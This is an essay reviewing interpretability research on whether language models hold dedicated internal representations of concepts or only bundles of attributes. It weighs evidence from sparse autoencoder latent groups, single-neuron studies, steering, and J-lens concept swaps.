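But the result depends on the texts. Suppose the texts also included descriptions of imaginary animals with every possible combination of attribute values, and the model represented them accurately. Three animal directions would no longer be enough to describe every vector, and the attributes would vary independently. The animals would stop being the atomic features even though the model's weights had not changed. The parts of the model that look up facts about elephants would still read the elephant direction, and the parts that deal with allergies would still read furriness.

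If the text a model processes mentions only a fixed list of foods, one or two at a time, the most efficient dictionary may have an entry for each food, such as cheese. If the text covers foods with every combination of the attributes dairy, solid, salty and aged, a dictionary of those attributes may be more efficient. Neither result would show which directions the model's later layers use.

Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* draws this distinction in general terms, between features of the activations, which help explain the activations' statistical structure, and features of the model, which the model uses in its own computations. In replies to comments, its writers add that the dictionary with the fewest active entries need not be the one the model uses, because another may be more convenient for later computations. One commenter suggested that researchers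 could work out the model's own units from its later computations. The writers answered that this concedes their point, since the activations alone are then not enough. The commenter still thought the difference hardly mattered, because one could find the effect of red by adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle".

The experiments on embedding models can't settle this, because the vector they study is the model's final output and no later layer reads it. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next place to test their predictions. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) has already tested a separate theory of atoms on Gemma and Llama models that generate text. The theory requires atoms to reconstruct activations accurately and to stay stable when the text changes. The paper found that neither neurons nor ordinary SAE features fully meet both requirements,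 and that the atoms it proposes instead do better on both. But these requirements also concern how well atoms describe activations, and a dictionary could meet them without matching the directions that later layers read.

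## Concepts carried by several features or neurons at once

Ablation and steering test more directly what later layers use. If several units carry a concept together, changing the whole group should have a larger effect than changing any one of them.

### Groups of latents for countries and words

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tried this on Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with 16,384 latents at each layer. Their prompts contain three examples and an unfinished fourth, for instance the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia followed by "The capital city of China is". They built groups of latents from one prompt at a time:

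1. At each layer, they kept any latent that was among the five most active on at least one token.
2. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers if the correlation between their values across the prompt's tokens was above 0.9.
3. They removed latents that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, because these are often too general to interpret.
4. Each set of latents that was still connected became a group.

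They then set all the latents in a group to zero and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Usually only two or three groups had much effect. For questions about countries, there was one group for the country and one for the relation, such as "capital". The main China group was the same whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency.

Labels were little help in finding these groups. No group from the prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included latents labelled as being about Scotland. The researchers therefore chose groups by hand, based partly on what the model predicted without them:

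| Prompt | Unchanged model | Country group off | "Capital" group off |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital of China | Beijing 97% | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5% | "the" 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4% |
| capital of Nigeria | Abuja 85% | "New" 7.7%, Islamabad 7.3%, Kathmandu 6.0% | Lagos 17%, "the" 12%, Nigeria 7.1% |

When the country group is turned off, the model still tends to name a capital, but of the wrong country. When the "capital" group is turned off, it still produces words related to the right country.

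The China group could be a bundle of attributes, though the second step tends to exclude any attribute that China shares with the other countries in the prompt. A latent for Asia, for example, would also be active on South Korea and Saudi Arabia. If it were equally active on one token for each of the three countries, its correlation with a latent active only on "China" would be below 0.6, so the two would not be linked and the Asia latent should have survived the ablation. With the China group ablated, the five most likely answers were all European capitals, so any such latent had little effect here.

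The group might still contain several different properties. Two latents active only on the token "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent. Or the group might be a single variable that the method followed through the layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so a direction for China from the first layer would still be in the second, and each layer's SAE could have its own latent for it.

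### Swapping one country for another

To test the groups on new text, Deng and colleagues asked plain questions without examples. They set the latents for the country in the question to zero and raised those for another country to a fixed fraction of their highest recorded value. They did the same with relations, and with both at once. A swap succeeded if the model gave the right answer for the new country or relation:

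| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital, currency and language of 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| translation of 11 words into three languages | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| five changes to 8 verbs, such as past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

When the researchers replaced China with Nigeria in a question about China's main language, the model gave "English" a probability of 71%, and Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo were among the next most likely answers. When they replaced China with Nigeria and also "capital" with "currency" in a question about China's capital, the model answered "Naira". The country results were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B.

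These success rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the steering strengths that worked best on the same questions they used to measure success. Raising a country's latents to 10% of their highest value succeeded 96% of the time, but raising them to 25% succeeded only 22% of the time. A group of latents can also steer the model while representing something other than its name suggests. When the researchers steered towards the past tense of "sink", the model sometimes produced "sought" or "slid", so the group for "sink" may have partly represented words that start with S.

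Deng and colleagues repeated the country experiments with only the latent whose ablation changed the output most. This worked 83% of the time for countries, 83% for relations and 75% for both, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for the full groups. They conclude that populations of features represent concepts. However, zeroing one latent in one layer leaves any copies in other layers untouched, so a group would also do better if all its latents stood for the same variable. Eight of the ten country groups start in the first layer, and the China group spans nearly every layer. The study compares only full groups with single latents. Comparing one "China" latent per layer with several different latents from a single layer would help distinguish the two explanations.

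Turning off a country's group hardly affected the other countries. Accuracy on the remaining country questions stayed at 100%, and translation accuracy fell only to 93%. This is weak evidence against the idea that the model stores China mainly as attributes it also uses for Japan. Turning off a group that contained such attributes should have lowered accuracy on questions about Japan, but the method largely filters them out before the test.

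The clearest sign of separate features comes from some failures with the word "fish". When Deng and colleagues turned off the fish group and raised the group for another word, the model often produced translations of water-related words. Steering from "fish" to "here" gave the Spanish and German words for "sea", and steering from "fish" to "run" gave a Spanish word for "river". Apparently, something related to water had stayed active and combined with the new word. This could be one of several attributes that together represent fish, or a related topic that the model represents alongside a dedicated variable for fish. Deng and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal.

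### Features made of neurons

An SAE learns its directions from scratch. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, instead looked for features among combinations of neurons. They recorded the neurons of one MLP layer over many tokens and arranged the values in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then approximated it as a product of two smaller matrices:

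$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a pattern of neurons, and $Y$ gives the strength of each pattern on each token. Strengths cannot be negative, so the method can only add patterns, which encourages it to find the parts that make up a whole. The researchers set all but the largest entries in each pattern to zero. They used 100 to 400 patterns per layer on several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small.

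The patterns for related concepts overlap. For example, the patterns for the days of the week share a core set of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. In a made-up example with four neurons, Monday could be (3, 2, 1, 0) and Tuesday (3, 2, 0, 1). The first two neurons would indicate a day of the week, and the last two would indicate which day. When the researchers applied the same factorisation to the patterns themselves, patterns for narrow concepts such as JavaScript and Python combined into a broader one for programming, which is the reverse of feature splitting.

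Fedzechkina and colleagues had also found that similar concepts share neurons, but they did not change the neurons' activity. Shafran and colleagues steered the models with their patterns. They started each text with "I think that", added a pattern at seven strengths and with either sign, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. The patterns were better than both SAE latents and differences between average activations at moving the text towards the intended concept while keeping it fluent. They detected concepts about as well as public SAEs. More than 75% of the patterns resembled the activations of sentences about their concept more than those of neutral sentences, although any positive difference counted, however small.

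A concept can have its own neurons without having its own dimension. A neuron affects later layers through the vector it adds to the residual stream, and several neurons can add vectors in the same plane. The neurons that belong only to Monday, which remain once the shared core of the pattern is removed, are therefore not necessarily Monday's identity component. They might only move the activation vector to Monday's place on the circle that Engels and colleagues found.

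The number of patterns affects how finely the factorisation divides concepts, much as dictionary size does for an SAE. With only 100 patterns for a layer, it may have to use one pattern for all cheese, but with more it may separate cheddar from brie.

### Whether single neurons are readable

For years, researchers mostly believed that single neurons would make little sense, because features are combinations of neurons. The median neuron in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models are understandable, and that neurons had seemed otherwise largely because of poor tools and the peculiarities of early models.

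The argument depends on how one counts. Many current models compute a neuron's activation as the product of two numbers:

$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the input, $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's two sets of weights, and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative. The neuron adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $v_i$ is a fixed vector, so a negative activation subtracts the vector that a positive one adds. Cammarata calls the two signs *poles* and counts them separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

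These percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata considers the 90% a rough guide rather than a precise measurement, and thinks such mixtures arise because neurons acquire related uses as they develop. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Each step is understandable, even though "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy" and has no obvious connection to it.

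Suppose a neuron like the Titanic one activates most strongly on cheese and more weakly on butter and milk. It could be a cheese neuron that also responds to related foods, or a dairy neuron that responds most to cheese. It would count as clean in either case, because "one main job" describes both.

Cammarata also gives an example of misleading joint activity. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network had stored the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

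#### Keeping 320 neurons out of 4,096

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the essay, supports it with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer of this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of the many small MLPs, called experts. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

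Tigges and colleagues studied what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then sorted its activations into *modes* by these connections. Most neurons had one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some had several, and the researchers accept that some neurons combine unrelated functions.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested it in three ways:

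- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- When the researchers removed the neuron and put back values simulated from the description, they undid 73% of the damage that they could have undone. This test covered only strong activations.
- Agents wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

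The first test is fairly easy to pass, since random text rarely relates to a neuron's subject. A description of a cheese neuron as a dairy neuron would probably pass. The second test is harder because the simulated values have to reproduce some of the neuron's effect on the model.

Other studies support the view that neurons are useful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how models compute their outputs and found that explanations in terms of neurons can be as sparse as ones in terms of SAE features. But a sparse explanation can still involve many neurons. Even the pruned Qwen model uses 320 neurons from the chosen experts in each layer for each token, so if each neuron had one clear function, a layer could still be performing up to 320 functions at once.

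#### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, describe what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire. They interpret the neuron's vector $v_i$ with the J-lens, a tool that turns a vector inside the model into words. They then check the results by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

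One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron has a single effect on the output, which is to promote the word "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate it does not mention the name. A neuron that promotes "cheese" in recipes, stories about mousetraps and a photographer's instructions could also seem to mix unrelated subjects, although it might represent the word more than the food.

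Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Cammarata's 90% measures something different: it is an estimate of the share of poles that have one main function across many texts. The John neuron counts as clean by Shone and Dunlap's measure, despite its assorted inputs, because that measure concerns what a neuron adds in each case.

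Researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Suppose a component that detects "cheese" needs a total input of at least 2, and five neurons each contribute 1. Switching off any three leaves the answer unchanged, but switching off a fourth makes it fail. This would happen whether the five neurons carried copies of one cheese signal or represented different things, such as fondue, milk and Switzerland. The second arrangement seems closer to what the models do, because the neurons involved in a fact generally represent different concepts related to it.

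### Objections to the neuron results

Some researchers disagree that neurons are this easy to interpret. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features and that its role depends on the context. Part of the conflict may come from confusing neurons with the residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, so the vectors they write have to overlap even if every neuron has a single clear meaning.

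#### Larger models use more neurons per token

The figure of 320 neurons comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, the study fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within it. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, the share of neurons needed fell with size. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

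| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase comes from depth, since the smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The number per layer rises about sixfold, from about 780 to about 4,600. The test is also somewhat stricter for large models, because their loss starts lower and 2.9% of it is a smaller amount.

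Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that models are becoming simple in the sense of using only a handful of neurons at a time. It is weaker evidence about how many neurons represent each concept. A large model may use more neurons on a sentence about fondue because it spreads the concept of cheese over more of them, or because it also represents the region, the recipe and the writer's tone, and counting the neurons used doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

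The Qwen result also looks less impressive when the count includes the model's shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. The shared expert processes every token, whichever other experts the router chooses. By inneratom-ai's calculation, their rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together would reduce the share needed to 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. A neuron seems to respond to few distinct tokens if the router sends it only a narrow range of tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. Inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

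#### The choice of text

Another objection is that neurons may seem clean only on familiar text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the Goodfire results depend on, and whether they would hold for patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, for gibberish, or for prompts designed to defeat its safety training. The post reports no experiments of its own, so these questions remain open there.

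The doubt is serious for cheese even without such unusual prompts. A neuron for aged food and a neuron for cheese would fire on many of the same passages, and an agent shown only those passages might describe both neurons the same way.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) suggests how to make the choice of text less arbitrary. It treats any claim that a neuron responds to a concept as the result of two choices: which inputs to show the model and what arithmetic to apply to the activations. For the concept of a for loop, which is code that repeats instructions, it uses texts that contain for loops, a fixed set of texts in which the token "for" plays another role, and a sample of ordinary code. For cheese, the equivalents of the last two would be a photographer's "say cheese" and a sample of everyday text. The first would expose neurons that respond to the word rather than the food, and the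 second would expose neurons that are active most of the time.

### How readable neurons can share a variable

A neuron that passes all these tests, fires for cheese and adds "cheese" to the output could still be one of many that carry the concept, since other neurons in its layer or in later layers might also add "cheese". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen for their meaning usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers may do better because they can combine information from many neurons, although the labels also give them an advantage.

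The opposite mistake is also possible. A group of neurons may look like a bundle of attributes when together they write a single variable for cheese. Take nine neurons that fire together on texts about cheese, each with a clear attribute such as dairy, salty or aged. Suppose that each adds 0.9 along its attribute's direction and 0.3 along a direction that all nine share, and that these ten directions are at right angles. Within any one neuron's vector, the attribute makes up 90% of the squared length (0.81 out of 0.90), so a label such as "dairy" fits well. But the nine attributes point in different directions, while the shared parts add up. In the sum of the nine vectors, the squared lengths are

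$$\text{attributes: } 9 \times 0.9^2 = 7.29 \qquad\qquad \text{shared part: } (9 \times 0.3)^2 = 7.29$$

Half of the total is now an identity component that would not appear in any of the labels. With 30 such neurons, its share would be 77%. A later layer could get a strong signal for cheese from the shared direction alone, without combining the attributes. If the neurons lacked this shared component, they could still fire on the same texts and have much the same labels, but a layer that relied on the shared direction would get no signal.

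## Whether one internal handle controls every use of a concept

Neurons labelled "dairy" and "aged" may share a direction for cheese. Researchers can test this by changing the proposed direction and watching the output. Observation alone isn't enough, because a direction could track cheese perfectly in every text and still have no effect, like the coloured light on Thomas and French's food-serving machine.

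One effect on the output isn't enough either. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a definition of representing a concept close to Chalmers's two conditions, information and use. A dairy feature could meet both conditions for cheese, since it is active whenever cheese is the subject and affects some of what the model writes about it.

A dedicated representation should meet a stricter criterion: it should act as a *single handle* for the concept. If researchers change one internal variable from "cheese" to "bread" and nothing else, every answer that depends on that food should change. The main ingredient should change from milk to flour, the shop from a cheesemonger's to a baker's, and the French name from "fromage" to "pain". Answers about other foods in the same text should stay the same.

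If a model represents cheese only as a bundle of attributes, changing one attribute should change only some of its answers. Switching off the dairy feature should change the answer about cheese's main ingredient, have little effect on an answer about its saltiness, and affect answers about yoghurt in much the same way. To make the model treat cheese as bread in every answer, researchers would have to change all the attributes.

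Features that only fire together might also be controlled along a single direction. In Bushnaq's hypothetical model, the elephant direction is a weighted sum of 50 attributes, so moving along it changes all 50. Finding that one direction controls every use of a concept therefore wouldn't show that the concept has an identity component.

### Bridges and cities

In the best-known intervention, the Golden Gate Bridge steering of 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Ronge and colleagues recall a less dramatic case from the same research. Before steering, the model answered "Walk" when asked for the best way to a grocery store down the street. When researchers set a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum, the model recommended walking across the bridge. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, an online commentary, accepts that if a feature reliably predicts a concept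 and affects behaviour, it is probably about that concept, at least roughly.

That seems right, but it doesn't show that the bridge latent is a single handle for the concept. If it were, replacing it with a latent for the Brooklyn Bridge should make the model give the Brooklyn Bridge's location, colour and builders whenever it is asked about the original bridge. Raising a latent far above its normal range only makes a subject more prominent. Nor would one expect a model to claim to be a bridge if its bridge variable were working normally. Later in 2024, Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias and politics, and found a "sweet spot" of steering factors between −5 and 5 within which the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. So steering can leave a model's general knowledge largely intact, but that doesn't show what the steered feature represents.

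In another 2024 project, *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues studied the opposite question of whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without changing the others. Their benchmark covers entities such as cities, each with several attributes. For example, a method might try to change the country that the model assigns to Paris while leaving the city's language alone. It is scored both on changing the chosen attribute and on preserving the rest. The method that did best on Llama 2 7B was trained on both goals at once and could use any directions in the activations, rather than only whole neurons.

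Success on RAVEL means a city's attributes are at least partly separable where the edit takes place, but the model could still have a single variable for Paris. It could form that variable in an early layer, use it to look up the country and the language, and hold the results separately from then on. An edit to the early variable would change all the attributes together, while an edit in a later layer could change the country without changing the language.

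### The same features in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues came closer to testing one representation across several uses. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same features were active each time. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave a word for "cold" in whichever language the question used. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", it gave a synonym in the language of the question.

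This would be hard to explain if the model had separate variables for each language's words, as the editing method that treats "cheese" and "fromage" separately might suggest. But Lindsey and colleagues edited groups of related features they had assembled by hand, so the "smallness" they replaced could have been several features that fire together. Arora and colleagues later studied another task from the same paper, in which the model must go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as mapping a city to its state, and could change the output by steering them.

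Researchers still disagree about how much languages share representations inside a model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a conflict between earlier studies in which models seem to process other languages through representations biased towards English and studies that find grammatical features shared by several languages.

### How the J-lens finds a direction for each word

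The most systematic tests of a single handle so far come from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory in neuroscience on which the brain has a small shared store that many separate processes can read. A representation that works like this in a language model would be a handle in the sense above. To look for such representations, the researchers developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

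1. They run the model on a text and take the activation vector at layer $\ell$ for one token.
2. They calculate how much a tiny change in each entry of that vector would change each entry of the final layer's vector, for the same token and for every later one. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
3. They average the tables over tokens and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which gives a single matrix for the layer:

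$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

4. They multiply it by $W_U$, the matrix with which the model turns its final vector into a score for every token. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in layer $\ell$ that belongs to one token.

The dot product of an activation vector with the "cheese" row measures how strongly, on average, that vector would push the model towards writing "cheese" now or later. The averaging in step 3 matters because a direction might promote "cheese" in any one text for reasons specific to that text.

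The lens often shows words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers.

The J-lens produces a direction for every token in the vocabulary, regardless of the model's internal structure. Suppose a model has only variables for dairy, solid, salty and aged, and raising any of them makes "cheese" more likely. The J-lens will still return a "cheese" direction that combines those four variables. Finding such a direction therefore doesn't show whether the model has a dedicated representation of cheese. To learn that, researchers need to test what else the direction controls.

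The directions also overlap heavily. *J-space, open models*, by Elie, reports experiments that an AI agent ran with little supervision. In the middle layers of open models, the directions for 4,096 common tokens spread over the equivalent of only 200 to 600 independent directions, so changing "cheese" usually changes the readings for "butter" and "milk" too.

Words that take more than one token, as "Gruyère" may, have no J-lens direction of their own. For these words, Gurnee and colleagues instead average the model's activations over passages written so that the word comes next. Using these averages to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

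### One swap, many questions

To exchange two concepts, the researchers put their directions side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, work out how much of each the activation vector contains, and swap the two amounts:

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which accounts for any overlap between the directions. The function $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$, and $\alpha$ is normally 1. For example, if the direction for cheese is (1, 0, 0), the direction for bread is (0, 1, 0) and the vector is (5, 1, 2), the result is (1, 5, 2). The third number, which might represent anything else about the text, stays the same.

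Swapping the model's "spider" direction for its "ant" direction on the question about legs changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, this kind of swap produced the right new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model used "spider" to work out the number, rather than that the "spider" direction simply contained some "8".

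The closest match to the single-handle criterion is an experiment that applies one swap to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that Sonnet 4.5 gave. The researchers repeated this with four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, asking four kinds of question about each category:

| Category | Swaps that gave the right new answer |
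|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| Total | 76 of 192 |

For countries, this is strong evidence that different parts of the model read the same direction. The same may not hold for cheese, which is an everyday noun like the animals, because swaps between animals rarely worked. Doubling the strength raised the total to 101, but in the three-number example $\alpha = 2$ would give (−3, 9, 2), with a negative amount of cheese and more bread than the original amount of cheese. The model may never produce such a vector on its own.

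The failures mostly occurred where the original concept's direction was only weakly active to begin with. They could mean either that the model represents numbers without any single handle, or that it has one that the direction for the number word does not capture.

The direction for an English word can also control an answer in another language. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and swapped the directions of "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed to the Chinese word for "long". This fits the 2025 results, though this time the researchers edited the directions of four particular words rather than groups of features assembled by hand.

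#### A small part of the vector does most of the work

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of a concept's representation. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the activations over a set of prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split the result into a combination of at most 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance. On 90 questions with an unstated step, swapping it gave the right new answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-lens readings at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%.

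So the size of what remains after a subtraction is a poor guide to its importance. If researchers subtracted the attributes of cheese from the vector for cheese and 90% of the vector was left, that 90% might have very little effect on the model's output.

A part made of 25 word directions could itself be a bundle, but swapping only the direction for the concept's name worked just as well, at 60%. This is better evidence for one handle, although the name's direction may contain attributes. When the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". These could be separate concepts that "shark" activates, or one concept that several overlapping directions pick up.

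Another experiment suggests that, beyond the early layers, the model represents a country as one thing. The researchers replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two, such as 60% France and 40% China, and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation vector moved smoothly from one country to the other. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. If each attribute had switched at a different mixture, the vector should have moved more gradually. Still, the attributes could switch together without a variable for the country if they reinforced one another, as the properties do in Yudkowsky's network with no central unit.

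### Uses that the handle does not reach

Even where a swap works, it doesn't change everything. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named, asked about them, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the tokens of the question:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| name the language | Spanish | French |
| name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Hugo |
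| say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| detect an inserted French sentence | yes | yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. Hugging Face's *J-Space* interprets them as two routes for the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for report and flexible reasoning. However, the swap did not change the passage itself, so the model could still have used the Spanish words in it.

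A second case avoids this problem because the researchers made the swap at every token. They gave the model text with lines of roughly equal length and swapped any count in the forties for one in the sixties. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 65 instead of 46. When asked for the first letter of the number, it answered S instead of F. But when it continued the text, it still broke lines in the original place, and the lens showed no numbers. The model must have tracked line length in some other form.

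Neither the language nor the line length has a single handle by the strict criterion. Similarly, a model might use a variable for cheese to answer questions about cheese but finish the sentence about fondue without it.

A direction's role can also change between layers. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied a country, such as France, without naming it, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in the last part of the workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it in the first part hardly affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. An experimenter who tested only one layer and one question could easily conclude that the direction did nothing.

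### Results on open models

Most of these experiments used Anthropic's models. Gurnee and colleagues published code for the lens, and others have tried it on different models. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) used the lens on Qwen3-1.7B to build steering vectors from a few words related to a behaviour. This worked well for simple behaviours, such as writing everything in capitals, but was brittle for complex ones that a few words can't capture.

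Elie found the same broad division into early, middle and late layers in open models. At most a quarter of the immediate effect of a change at one token carried over to the next token, and in the two models with longer tests the effect kept fading with distance. That may be why Gurnee and colleagues usually make their swaps at every token. These results support the lens as a tool, but they are about steering and layers. The France-to-China test bears most directly on whether one handle controls every use of a concept.

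*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, adds that the space the lens finds is only meant to approximate the one the model uses.

### Steering with a single neuron

Steering directions can come from single neurons as well as from a lens or an SAE. Shone and Dunlap steered open models with the vectors that single neurons add to the residual stream. They chose the neurons without any training, using the passages that activate them, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings. The chosen vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did. In their companion study, a neuron's vector kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which may help explain why one vector can steer a model so well.

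If one neuron's vector can make a model write about cheese, later parts of the model clearly use that vector's direction. But the direction might be a cheese direction that many neurons share, or it might be only one of several signals that can each make the model write about cheese when strong enough.

### Why steering can work without a handle

Suppose the part of a model that detects cheese uses a direction $r$ of length one, and researchers steer along another direction $v$ of length one. Ignoring the rescaling that most models apply before each layer, the detector's input changes by

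$$\alpha\,(v \cdot r)$$

Suppose cheese normally gives a component that reads along direction $r$ an input of 5. If the cosine similarity between $r$ and another direction $v$ is only 0.1, steering along $v$ at strength 50 has the same effect on that component as cheese. But $v$ could represent dairy, France, or nothing in particular, so successful steering at high strength shows little more than that $v$ and $r$ are correlated. A swap at normal strength is better evidence, especially if the same swap changes many different answers and swaps along other directions correlated with the concept do not.

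In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A direction may therefore have no definite meaning until one specifies how much of it to add. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer the model towards their own task but, when added together, steer it towards an unrelated third. If features simply added up, the sum should have produced a combination of the first two tasks.

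The model's own variables may be better behaved than these vectors, since training searched specifically for vectors with these odd properties. This objection seems reasonable to me, because a vector that can trigger four behaviours need not be one the model ever produces on its own. However, Hewitt sees no reason to call vectors from SAEs or differences of averages more natural, and asks anyone who disagrees to say exactly what "natural" means. The objection also doesn't help someone who has found a vector by steering tell whether it is one of the model's own variables.

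Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's 2024 experiments using Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs, and reproduced basic feature extraction and steering. But the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and latents for similar themes were hard to tell apart. A coffee feature also activated on coffins, presumably because the words begin with the same letters. A latent labelled "cheese" could have a similar flaw, and a few successful demonstrations might not reveal it. Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus less on interpreting internal representations and more on reliably predicting and controlling what models write.

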